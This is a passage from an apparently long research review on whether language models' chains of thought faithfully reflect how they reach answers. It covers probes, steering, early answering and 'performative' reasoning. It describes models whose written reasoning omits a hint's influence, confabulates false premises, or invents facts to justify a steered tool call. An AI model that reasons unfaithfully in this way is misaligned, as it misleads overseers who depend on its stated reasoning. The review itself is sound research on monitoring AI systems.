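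The corrected measure rose with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit), so Bentham and colleagues doubt that it measures faithfulness at all. But the correction itself creates part of this link, because it divides a model's result by how often the model repeats a letter after the options are reordered. With four options, a model that always answers correctly repeats its letter only about a quarter of the time, so the correction multiplies its result by about four, while the result for a model that always picks "A" stays the same.

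The results on addition problems were less clear than in the original study. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one changed its answers most, for both two-digit and three-digit numbers. Bentham and colleagues note that three sizes may be too few to show where the turning point lies.

### Ordinary, reasoning and distilled models

Newer models differ in training as well as size. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of model on multiple-choice questions that call for common sense, reading, logic or science. Three ordinary chat models had no special training to reason at length. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, learned to do so through reinforcement learning. Three distilled models learned by imitating chains of thought from a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

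The ordinary models changed their first answer after reasoning in 25% of cases, the reasoning models in 24% and the distilled models in 65%. Datta and colleagues tested five open reasoning models and found that the forced answer never changed during the chain on 50% to 68% of multiple-choice questions.

The averages hide large differences between tests. The table shows accuracy in percent, before and after reasoning, for one model of each kind. All three models have 32 billion parameters. LSAT is the American law school admission test.

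| Test | Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 87 → 86 | 85 → 84 | 19 → 86 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | 87 → 82 | 86 → 89 | 86 → 86 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | 85 → 83 | 85 → 91 | 79 → 85 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | 34 → 36 | 32 → 89 | 37 → 80 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36 → 47 | 42 → 63 | 38 → 61 |

Analytical reasoning questions ask, for example, who can sit where under a set of rules. Without visible reasoning, the ordinary model and the reasoning model are about equally accurate on these questions. With it, the reasoning model improves by 57 percentage points, while the ordinary model improves much less. The reasoning model must therefore have changed its answer on at least 57% of the questions. Low accuracy without reasoning leaves room for reasoning to help, but whether it does depends on how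 well the model has learned to use it.

The distilled model's low score on CommonsenseQA probably has a different cause, the demand for an immediate answer, as with Kimi-K2.5 when it had to reply in one word. Its 19% is about what guessing among five options would give, yet the same model answers 86% of the reading comprehension questions correctly without reasoning. The other two distilled models also start at 20% on CommonsenseQA, so the average of 65% probably overstates how much these models work out in writing.

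Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. In the ordinary models, it stayed almost level on most tests but changed more on GPQA. In the distilled models, it rose, often sharply and only at the last step. Qwen3-32B mostly resembled the ordinary models, while the probabilities in QwQ-32B changed more, even when its answer stayed the same. The text can therefore affect a model's confidence without changing its answer.

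Finally, they added a hint to some prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option, and looked at cases in which the model switched to that option. If the hint had settled the answer, the option should have had a high probability before any reasoning. It did in the reasoning models, even in chains that correctly gave the hint as the reason. In two smaller distilled models, the probability rose during the reasoning, so the chains influenced the answer, including chains that left out the hint's role.

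## Yes-or-no judgements

When a question has only two possible answers, one direction in activation space can describe which answer a model favours. Cox and colleagues probed for this direction and steered along it in five small chat models, using four kinds of judgement. The first task is about anachronisms and includes a question about an iPhone on the beaches of Iwo Jima. The second asks whether a statement fits a description of how three objects are ordered. The third asks whether an action is socially acceptable, and the fourth asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, for example "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up."

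### Readable answers and gains from reasoning

Each prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe uses the activations at that last colon. At each layer, μ_yes and μ_no are the average activations before "yes" and "no" answers. They give the probe's direction w and, for a new question with activation vector x, the score s:

w = μ_yes − μ_no, s = cos(x, w) = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

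The score is 1 if x points in the same direction as w and −1 if it points in the opposite direction. The options appeared in random order as A and B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. Cox and colleagues trained the probe on 500 questions per task and tested it on another 500. They reported the score from the layer that did best on the test questions, which may slightly inflate the lower scores.

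Each cell in the table gives the change in accuracy from written reasoning, in percentage points, followed by the AUC of the probe.

| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social acceptability | Sports plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.1 / 0.997 | −0.2 / 0.688 | +2.6 / 0.996 | +9.2 / 0.924 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.4 / 0.999 | +24.2 / 0.878 | −1.2 / 0.996 | +11.2 / 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −10.4 / 0.988 | +3.4 / 0.707 | −0.4 / 0.993 | +7.8 / 0.808 |
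| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 / 0.996 | +10.8 / 0.690 | −1.4 / 0.998 | +11.2 / 0.903 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 / 1.000 | +10.2 / 0.778 | −0.6 / 0.998 | +7.4 / 0.961 |
| Mean | +1.2 / 0.996 | +9.7 / 0.748 | −0.2 / 0.996 | +9.4 / 0.910 |

On average, the answer is least readable on logical deduction, where reasoning helps most. But reasoning helps almost as much on sports questions, where the answer is much easier to read. A sports question requires looking up the athlete's sport and the sport the action belongs to, then comparing them. This may fit into one forward pass more easily than working out the order of three objects.

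A low AUC can mean that a model works out the answer in its written reasoning, or that it cannot do the task at all. Cox and colleagues suggest the first explanation for the low AUCs on logical deduction. If that were the only cause, the models that gain most from reasoning should have the lowest AUCs, but within this task the opposite is closer to the truth. Gemma 2 9B gains the most and has the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gains nothing and has the lowest. The smaller model gets about 62% right with or without reasoning, not far above the 50% expected from guessing on an evenly split test. It has no reliable method for these puzzles, so a probe may have no computed answer to find.

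A high AUC can also accompany a large gain in accuracy. On anachronisms, reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%, although its final answer was perfectly readable before it reasoned. Part of this gain probably comes from the prompt. To get direct answers, Cox and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the worked examples, so the model no longer saw how to approach such questions. In another test, they kept the examples intact and replaced only the model's own reasoning with an ellipsis. Qwen2.5-7B then repeated 94% of its correct answers. These covered about 82% of all questions, well above the 75.2% it scored with direct answers.

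### Removing the reasoning or replacing it

The ellipsis test covered 50 correct answers for each model and task. A second test used the same kind of sample, but with misleading reasoning. The language model GPT-5 made small edits to the original reasoning, such as adding a negation or changing a word, so that the edited version implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, averaged over the five models, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

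| Task | Reasoning removed | Misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 7 (2–14) | 68 (52–78) |
| Logical deduction | 6 (0–20) | 32 (18–40) |
| Social acceptability | 1 (0–2) | 18 (10–38) |
| Sports plausibility | 24 (10–52) | 36 (16–54) |

On every task, misleading text changed more answers than removal did, but the gap was by far the largest on anachronisms. How readable the answer was beforehand does not predict how often misleading text changes it. Anachronisms and social acceptability both have a mean AUC of 0.996, but misleading text changed 68% of answers on anachronisms and 18% on social acceptability.

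Logical deduction is surprisingly resistant to misleading text, given that models are supposed to work out these answers mostly in their written reasoning. This may be because the puzzle states every fact the model needs, so it can check the misleading text against the question, but it has to rely on its memory to reject a false claim about when a device was invented.

The highest value for removal, 52%, comes from Gemma 2 9B on sports, where the AUC was 0.956. The model may not have needed its reasoning, since it got 77.8% of these questions right when asked to answer directly. The ellipsis itself may have changed its answers. If the model gave the same answer to every question after an ellipsis, about half of its answers would change.

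### Steering towards the opposite answer

Cox and colleagues steered each model at the layer where the probe worked best:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + αw, for every position t after the prompt, including those of the final answer.

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The researchers increased the strength in steps of 2, up to 20, and used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so every flip produced a wrong answer. Strong enough steering flipped more than half of the answers.

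Because any large disturbance can damage a model's reasoning, Cox and colleagues also tested random vectors of the same length at right angles to w, with a new vector for each question. These changed answers too, but at rates that levelled off near 50%, as they would if the model had started guessing. The probe's direction flipped more answers. The difference was clearest in the larger models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, because the random vectors disturbed them less.

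At high strengths, many responses no longer contained a usable answer, so most of the tests stopped before α reached 20.

### False premises and conclusions that do not follow

The text that a steered model writes may also help explain how steering works. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each wrong answer came with false premises and whether the conclusion followed from what the model had written.

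In confabulation, the model states something false that supports the wrong answer. When asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a steered Qwen2.5-1.5B equated it with whistleblowing and called it commendable. In non-entailment, the model's premises are true but its answer does not follow from them. Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

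Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows intact reasoning, because the model has to choose false premises that fit the conclusion. They take non-entailment as evidence that steering can change the answer without going through the text. Both arguments cover only part of the results. In a random sample of 200 labelled responses, 47 were confabulation and 40 were non-entailment, but 108 had both faults. Such incoherent text is what general damage to the model would produce, and it became more common as the steering grew stronger. (The labels are also somewhat noisy. GPT-5-mini gave 81.5% of the sample the same label when it judged the responses again.)

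Similar failures occur without steering. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examined 500 chains of thought in which models followed a misleading nudge, such as an appeal to authority or to what most people think. In 35% of the cases involving factual questions, the reasoning reached the correct conclusion but the final answer followed the nudge. This happened in only 16% of the cases involving moral questions, and in most of the other moral cases the nudge had distorted the reasoning. Reasoning about a moral question may therefore contain no correct conclusion that would alert a reader to the problem.

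*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* extends the steering result to questions with more options. At the end of each option, models from three families encode an estimate of how correct it is, and steering these estimates made the models confabulate reasons for the chosen option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

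### Reasoning models

The five chat models had no special training to reason at length. Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. Its AUCs were considerably lower than the chat models' on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering changed hardly more answers than random pushes did. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning made the final answer depend more on the written text.

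The result may also be due to the steering method. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left it out of their steering experiments because they thought this design required a different technique. They found a clear effect in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B.

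One study used a linear probe to predict a yes-or-no decision: whether a model would call an external tool, such as a weather service. On two benchmarks, the probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning with an AUC above 0.9 for both models tested. The AUC fell early in the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1.0 by the end. The probe's early and late predictions agreed in more than 80% of cases.

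At the highest strengths, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the model was steered. Steering along an unrelated direction, taken from a true-or-false task, reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it could not play music. When steered towards a tool call, it wrote that the tool did not fit the request but still set the volume to 100.

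On one of the benchmarks, two AI judges agreed on the label for 58 of the responses in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, settings or user intentions to justify the call. Steering away from a tool call more often led to long hesitation.

Steering also worked better on Qwen3-4B when it reasoned than when it answered immediately. In the test that pushed it towards a tool call on the same benchmark, steering changed 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without. This difference suggests that the written reasoning played some part in the decision. But Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the push throughout the text, so a longer response gave steering more chances to change the decision.

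### A decision or a feature of the question

A probe can predict an answer without detecting a decision. In the tool experiments, some prompts listed no tools, and a probe could use this fact to predict that the model would not call one. Likewise, a probe might use the word "iPhone" in a sentence about the Second World War to predict that a model will report an anachronism.

With reasoning, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered only 67.2% of the anachronism questions correctly, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that detected anachronisms perfectly but carried no other information about the model could reach an AUC of at most about 0.84, assuming that the model's errors were wrong answers and not unusable responses. The probe must therefore also predict many of the model's mistakes, though it could do so by detecting a surface feature that misleads the model, such as a modern-sounding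 word.

Cox and colleagues also converted each probe direction into the tokens it makes most likely. For anachronisms, the top five tokens included "impossible" in three of the models. For social acceptability, the "no" direction in the Qwen models favoured words such as "unacceptable" and "inappropriate". Many of the other tokens made no sense. Cox and colleagues conclude that the probe detects a general concept, such as impossibility, that determines the answer in context. If so, the model has judged the sentence before it writes, but may not have settled on a final answer.

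Comparing a probe with a classifier given only the question's text can show how much the activations add. Cox and colleagues report no such comparison, but Mendi and Bent (2026) made one in *Why2Speak*, where a model decides whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Before Qwen3-8B began reasoning, their probe predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664, compared with 0.631 from the text alone. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. They also trained a version of the model to decide immediately. For that version, a probe on the prompt's activations reached 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. So one version of a model can decide early and another late on the same kind of question.

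*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) predicted whether a model's conclusions would be correct, rather than what the model would answer. Before the answer began, four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, did better on new kinds of problem than any probe of the activations.

A model's early leaning can also differ from its final answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then gave the model's activations from just before the recommendation to a second model trained to describe activations in words. In five of six runs that ended correctly with "drive", the description was "walk". This is preliminary evidence from a single question, but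 it is consistent with the model starting with the wrong answer and occasionally correcting it late.

### How the strength of a belief affects the reasoning

Probes show which answer a model favours, but misleading reasoning overturns some of these answers far more easily than others. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measured how strongly three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters favoured an answer before reasoning. It calculated H, the measure of indecision that Xu and colleagues used for their probe, from the probabilities that a model gave to the options when it answered directly. A low H means a strong belief. On commonsense questions, strong beliefs in Mistral-7B were associated with shorter reasoning, more explanation of the favoured option and fewer arguments against the others.

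This pattern alone does not establish a bias, because models tend to be confident on easy questions, and those may need only a short explanation of the right answer. Stronger evidence is that when Mistral-7B was confident in a wrong answer, its reasoning seldom corrected it.

In another experiment, one model (the reader) had to answer questions using reasoning written by another. The researchers selected questions where the reasoning gave enough information to support a different answer from the one the reader had given directly. The table shows the percentage of these questions on which the reader then adopted the answer supported by the reasoning.

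| Questions | Reader | Strong belief | Medium | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General common sense | OLMo2-7B | 50 | 64 | 78 |
| | Mistral-7B | 51 | 72 | 83 |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | 42 | 43 | 57 |
| | Mistral-7B | 38 | 57 | 70 |

Both readers followed the text less often when their belief was strong. This may help explain why misleading reasoning changed so few answers about social acceptability in Cox and colleagues' experiment, although the models and questions were different. It would explain the many changed answers about anachronisms only if the models' beliefs there were weak. They could have been weak even with an AUC close to 1.0, because AUC does not measure how confident a model is about each question.

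The study also used 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require the model to recall several facts and combine them. When the prompt supplied the facts, the gain from reasoning rose from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral-7B and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama3-8B. The researchers say such increases occur because prior beliefs influence the model less when it does not have to recall the facts itself. For OLMo2-7B, however, the gain fell from 3.5 to 2.6 points, and with so few questions, differences of this size could be due to chance.

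In a small student project with three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, a misleading suggestion in the prompt changed at most 2.2% of answers to school word problems, but 4% to 41% of answers to multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and common sense.

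## Recall questions and graduate science questions

Probes on yes-or-no judgements took a single reading just before the reasoning began. Boppana and colleagues tracked the answer throughout much longer chains of thought, on two multiple-choice tests with four options per question. MMLU-Redux consists mostly of recall questions. It is a corrected version of MMLU, a test on which written reasoning adds little accuracy. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions in biology, chemistry and physics that require graduate-level expertise.

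Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident of its answer but goes on writing without revealing that confidence. The word comes from the maze study by Palod and colleagues, which examined the length of the reasoning rather than when the answer forms. Performative reasoning is slightly different from post-hoc reasoning. If a model began with "It's B, but let me check the other options", the rest might be post-hoc, but it would not be performative, because the reader would already know the answer. The term does not imply deception. Boppana and colleagues point out that training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so the text only has to be useful to the model.

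### Three readings of the same chain

The two main models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers prompted them to analyse each question step by step before giving an answer letter, which explains some of the text that looks unnecessary. The researchers used three methods to predict, at successive points in each chain of reasoning, the letter the model would finally choose, whether right or wrong.

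The first was an attention probe, which uses weights αₜ that add up to 1 to pool the activation vectors hₜ of all positions up to the chosen point into

z = Σ αₜ hₜ,

from which it calculates a probability for each of the four letters. Training determines both how the probe sets the weights and how it classifies the result. The researchers trained one probe per layer on MMLU chains cut at random points, and report the best layer. They used the same probes on GPQA, where further training on about 20 questions made almost no difference.

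The second was a forced answer, for which the experimenters compared the probabilities the model gave to the four letters.

For the third, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the question and the reasoning so far. Its instructions were to infer which option the first model would choose, without solving the question itself or treating discussion of an option as a preference for it. If the text didn't clearly point to an option, it had to reply "N/A".

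The best attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer on MMLU with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions. A linear probe given only one position reached 31.9%, barely above the chance level of about 28%. Boppana and colleagues think the model does not store its answer at every token, so a probe has to find the tokens that contain it. This would also explain why Cox and colleagues succeeded with linear probes, which always read the same token at the end of the prompt.

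An attention probe is more powerful, so it might solve the questions itself. As a control, the researchers trained one on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. But random labels contain no pattern that carries over to new questions, so even a very capable probe would fail this test. The forced answers are better evidence because they involve no trained probe and also matched the final answer on many MMLU questions from the start.

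### The gap in slopes

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, and the text reader reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

To compare the two patterns, Boppana and colleagues calculated each method's average accuracy in steps of 5% of the chain's length. They fitted a quadratic curve to the values for each method, took the slopes of the curves and averaged the difference between them:

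performativity rate = |ΔP − ΔM|

ΔP is the average slope for the probe or the forced answers, and ΔM is the average slope for the text reader. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% over the chain while the reader's rises from 40% to 100%, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.6, so the rate is 0.4. A rate near 0 means the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model's early answers improve.

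| Model and test | Probe vs. text reader | Forced answer vs. text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's rate on MMLU is about 35 times its rate on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, it is not quite twice as high. This weaker contrast also appears in the forced answers, so it is not due to the probe's lower average accuracy on GPT-OSS's science answers (50.7%, compared with 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1). The evidence that hard science questions bring out genuine reasoning therefore comes mainly from DeepSeek-R1. The GPT-OSS results are compatible with the opposing view that the model family matters more than difficulty.

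The rate also misses a constant gap between the probe and the reader. If the probe started 30 points ahead and stayed 30 points ahead, the slopes would be equal and the rate would be 0, even though the text would leave out answers the model already had. On GPQA, the probe and the forced answers did stay somewhat ahead of the reader. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's science chains, both methods missed the final answer in about 40% of cases. Two independent random guesses would both miss in 56%, so the model probably had some of these answers before it began to write.

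The reader's option to abstain widens the early gap further. The probe and the forced answer always give a letter, so a slight leaning or luck can produce a correct prediction, while a reader with equally weak evidence has to reply "N/A". The rule is justified because a capable reader could otherwise solve an easy question and predict the answer without using the chain. But it also means comparing the model's best guess at each point with a clear signal in the text.

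Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, compared probes with a reader that had to give an estimate every time. They forced Qwen3-32B to answer after each sentence of its reasoning and calculated how undecided it was between the options. Each method then had to predict this value from the activations or the text. On a set of almost entirely GPQA questions, attention probes explained 42% of the variation, GPT-5.2 explained 25% by reading the text, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies explained 15%. Linear probes did worse than always predicting the average. So an attention probe can find information that a reader misses, even on graduate science questions and when the reader cannot abstain. On other datasets, though, every method did worse than predicting the average, perhaps because the typical level of indecision was so different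 there.

### A history term and a line of Python

Boppana and colleagues illustrate performative reasoning with an MMLU question about a term from history. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had processed the prompt. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

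Their example of genuine reasoning also comes from MMLU. It asks what Python 3 outputs for

print tuple[0]

when the tuple is ('abcd', 786, 2.23, 'John', 70.2). In Python 2 this line prints the first item, but Python 3 requires brackets after "print", so it produces an error. The probe initially favoured option B, which follows the Python 2 rule, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model discussed the options. In the 38th paragraph, the model turned to the difference between the two versions. Both the text and the probe then switched to the correct answer.

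The second example shows that a model can still change its answer after a confident probe reading. Stopping it when the probe read 90% would have given the wrong option. The model changed its answer because it recalled one more fact, without a long calculation, which suggests that writing can help with recall when what the model first recalls is wrong.

### Models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters

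If performative reasoning depends on how hard a question is for the model, weaker models should do less of it on the same questions. Boppana and colleagues tested this on MMLU with four versions of Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how accurately the best probe predicted each model's final answer, averaged over the whole chain of thought.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Course over the chain |
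|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 55.4% | Near chance at first, steep rise in the second half |
| Distilled 7B | 64.5% | Mostly flat, then a late rise |
| Distilled 14B | 71.8% | Mostly flat, then a late rise |
| Distilled 32B | 73.4% | Mostly flat, then a late rise |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 88.0% | High almost from the start, then level |

The smaller models also had a smaller gap between probe and text reader, particularly in the first half of the chain. Boppana and colleagues conclude that smaller models depend more on their reasoning because the questions are harder for them. Consistent with this, Lanham and colleagues found that larger models change fewer answers after reasoning.

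All the models were given the same questions, so the number of steps in a question cannot explain the differences between them. The comparison does not show why the larger models differ from the smaller ones. They may store more facts, or they may be able to work out more in one forward pass.

DeepSeek-R1 differs from the distilled models in training as well as size. It learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning, while the distilled models learned to imitate its reasoning chains. The 7B, 14B and 32B distilled models had similar curves despite a more than fourfold difference in size. For the two larger ones, the probes failed at most layers, which may reflect a problem in training the probes rather than a property of the models. The researchers left GPQA out of this comparison because it was so hard for the small models that their answers collapsed onto particular letters.

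### Reconsidering an answer

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". If these phrases were only for show, they should be just as common when the model's confidence is high. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to label every point where a reasoning chain backtracked, reported a new insight or questioned an earlier step. They then set apart the chains in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout.

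On MMLU, 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 chains (41%) met this standard. They contained 0.020 changes of course per paragraph, compared with 0.045 in the other chains. For GPT-OSS, 124 of 514 chains (24%) met it, with 0.053 changes of course per paragraph, compared with 0.096 in the others. By this stricter count, GPT-OSS is much less performative on MMLU than DeepSeek-R1, although their slope rates are almost equal.

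The paper's abstract says that such turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's belief. The data show a weaker link, since confident chains still had about half as many turns as the others. The comparison also sorts chains by confidence rather than by whether the belief shifted, so a chain in which the model stays unsure throughout counts as less confident even if its leading answer never changes. Difficulty alone could also produce the link, since hard questions make models both less certain and more likely to reconsider.

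The researchers also looked for shifts close to the turns, defining a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading option's probability from one paragraph to the next. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten paragraphs of a shift as when there was no shift nearby. The pattern did not hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the turns sometimes came before the shifts, and the results changed with the size of the window and the threshold. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain about the question, but poor evidence that its answer changed at that moment.

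### Stopping when the probe is confident

A program can also use a probe to end the reasoning early, stopping the model as soon as the probe's probability for one option reaches a chosen threshold and taking that option as the answer. This works only if the probe's confidence is accurate, meaning that readings of 90% are right about 90% of the time. The DeepSeek-R1 probe's confidence was roughly accurate on both tests, but the GPT-OSS probe was overconfident on GPQA.

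Boppana and colleagues report these results for a threshold of 95%. Accuracy is relative to what the model achieves with its full reasoning.

| Model and test | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |

(The 80% saving on MMLU in the paper's abstract is higher than the figure in this table, which comes from the researchers' own summary.)

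Here the two models are similar, as both could skip a little more than twice as large a share of their tokens on MMLU as on GPQA. The 35-fold contrast for DeepSeek-R1 is therefore due in large part to the slope measure. Even on GPQA, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a third of its tokens after the probe had reached 95%, and leaving them out did not lower accuracy. The slight gain to 100.8% is about one question on a test of this size.

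On MMLU, stopping early lowered accuracy by 3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 5% for GPT-OSS. Some of the added errors may be ones the model would have corrected in the remaining text, as in the Python example. Others may have occurred because the probe misread the model.

### Knowledge, difficulty and number of steps

Boppana and colleagues attribute the contrast between the tests to the kind of thinking they require, which is mainly recall for MMLU and several steps of reasoning for GPQA. But GPQA questions also call for rarer knowledge, and models get more of them wrong. An early reading can match the final answer only if the model usually keeps its first answer, which is less likely on a hard test, whether the difficulty comes from reasoning or rare knowledge. With only two benchmarks, the study cannot separate these explanations.

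Individual questions do not always fit the labels. Ivanova and colleagues describe a question that asks which of four technical statements about the molecular biology of the COVID-19 virus is false. Qwen3-32B's answer was certain from the first sentence of its reasoning, but the model still went through all four statements. The question requires specialist knowledge, but a model with that knowledge may need hardly any intermediate results. The Python question is much more elementary, yet the model changed its answer late in its reasoning.

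MMLU could provide a better test, because its 57 subjects include both history and mathematics. Comparing its recall questions with calculations that the model answers equally accurately without reasoning would keep the format and the probe's training the same. Boppana and colleagues report only averages over all the subjects.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and did not find the same simple division between easy and hard tests. After each reasoning step, they applied the model's output matrix to its activations to get a probability for the correct answer. They counted the model as committed if this probability was above 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the text, and scored each model by the share of steps on which the two measures agreed.

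On GPQA-Diamond, all nine models scored between 0.70 and 0.81. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four models scored about 0.9 and the other five between 0.13 and 0.25. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.90 and Qwen2.5-14B 0.19. Such a large gap between two sizes of the same model probably has more to do with the measurement, for example how each model writes its answers, than with how they reason. The text check also counts an answer as given once it appears, even if the model was only listing the options, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model decided early.

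Li and colleagues also found that agreement tended to be lower where written reasoning raised accuracy more (r = −0.42 across 35 pairings of model and test). We would expect the opposite if performative text appeared mainly on easy questions, where reasoning adds little. But a single planning task accounts for much of the first correlation, and the rank correlation was weaker (−0.25) and could be due to chance.

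Measured rates of performative reasoning also depend heavily on the definition. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) count a step as performative if it comes after the first point at which the model would answer correctly if forced to stop reasoning. They trained a probe to recognise such steps and report the share of chains whose overall probe score exceeds 0.9. This share was 1.6% for a distilled 7B model on MMLU-Redux and 26.7% for an 8B model on competitive programming. The models differ, and both had received further reinforcement learning, so the figures do not show that programming is more performative than recall. They are also not comparable with the rate of 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1, which measures how quickly a text reader catches up with a probe.

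## Where the answer settles in mathematics and logic problems

The probes that tracked DeepSeek-R1's answers on exam questions only had to distinguish between four letters. The answer to a mathematics problem can be any number or expression, so researchers mostly use what the model writes to find where its answer settles, through early answering, free continuation or corrupted steps. These methods can give different results even for the same model and test.

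### The largest jump in confidence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used early answering on GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The models worked on MATH-500, AIME 2025 competition problems, GPQA-Diamond and the logic grids of ZebraLogic. After every sentence, the experimenters recorded pᵢ, the probability of the most likely first token of the forced answer. They place the settling point, which they call the commitment boundary, at the sentence that raises this probability most:

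Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, i* = arg max Δᵢ, for i from 1 to n,

where n is the number of sentences. Suppose the probability is 0.10 before any reasoning and then 0.12, 0.15, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 after each of five sentences. The third sentence adds 0.70 and no other adds more than 0.05, so the boundary lies there, 60% of the way through.

In GPT-OSS 20B's chains on MATH-500, the largest jump was a median of 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually appeared abruptly. GPT-OSS 20B's boundary fell 43% to 68% of the way through the text, depending on the test. Gemma 4 often reached its boundary after only 13% to 23% of the text, so it wrote more than three quarters of its reasoning afterwards.

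The formula picks a sentence in every chain, even if confidence rises gradually. It also measures confidence in whatever answer the model gives, so the largest jump could come from a wrong guess that the model later drops. Scalena and colleagues checked for this and found that nearly all confident answers after the boundary matched the final answer.

Before the boundary, GPT-OSS 20B often had no confident answer, but in many chains it was temporarily confident in an answer other than its final one. On MATH-500, chains with these temporary answers averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the others. The temporary answers seem to depend on the problem, because separate chains on the same problem mostly passed through the same ones. On ZebraLogic, the model was confident in most forced answers that differed from its final one, so a confident forced answer to a logic puzzle is poor evidence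 that the model has finished.

Sentences that open with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so they give a reader little help in spotting when an answer settles. Boppana and colleagues had found fewer changes of course in chains where the probe was confident throughout. The two results are compatible because the first compares parts of the same chain and the second compares whole chains.

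### Changing numbers before and after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the later text affects the answer by changing numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on AIME 2025. They raised or lowered a random share of the numbers by one to five, then forced the model to give a new answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
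|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

Part of this difference comes from the experiment's design. When the experimenters changed numbers before the boundary, they deleted everything after it, so the model could not find the correct values there. But they left the original working in place when they changed numbers after the boundary. Keeping the later text when changing the early numbers would have made the comparison fairer.

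Changing half of the numbers in the text after the boundary altered 28% of the answers, although the paper concludes that this text has little or no influence on the answer. The model gives the same answer when the text is missing, but wrong numbers in it can still mislead the model. Misleading reasoning had a similar effect on the anachronism questions, whose answers were readable in advance.

### Problems the model can already solve

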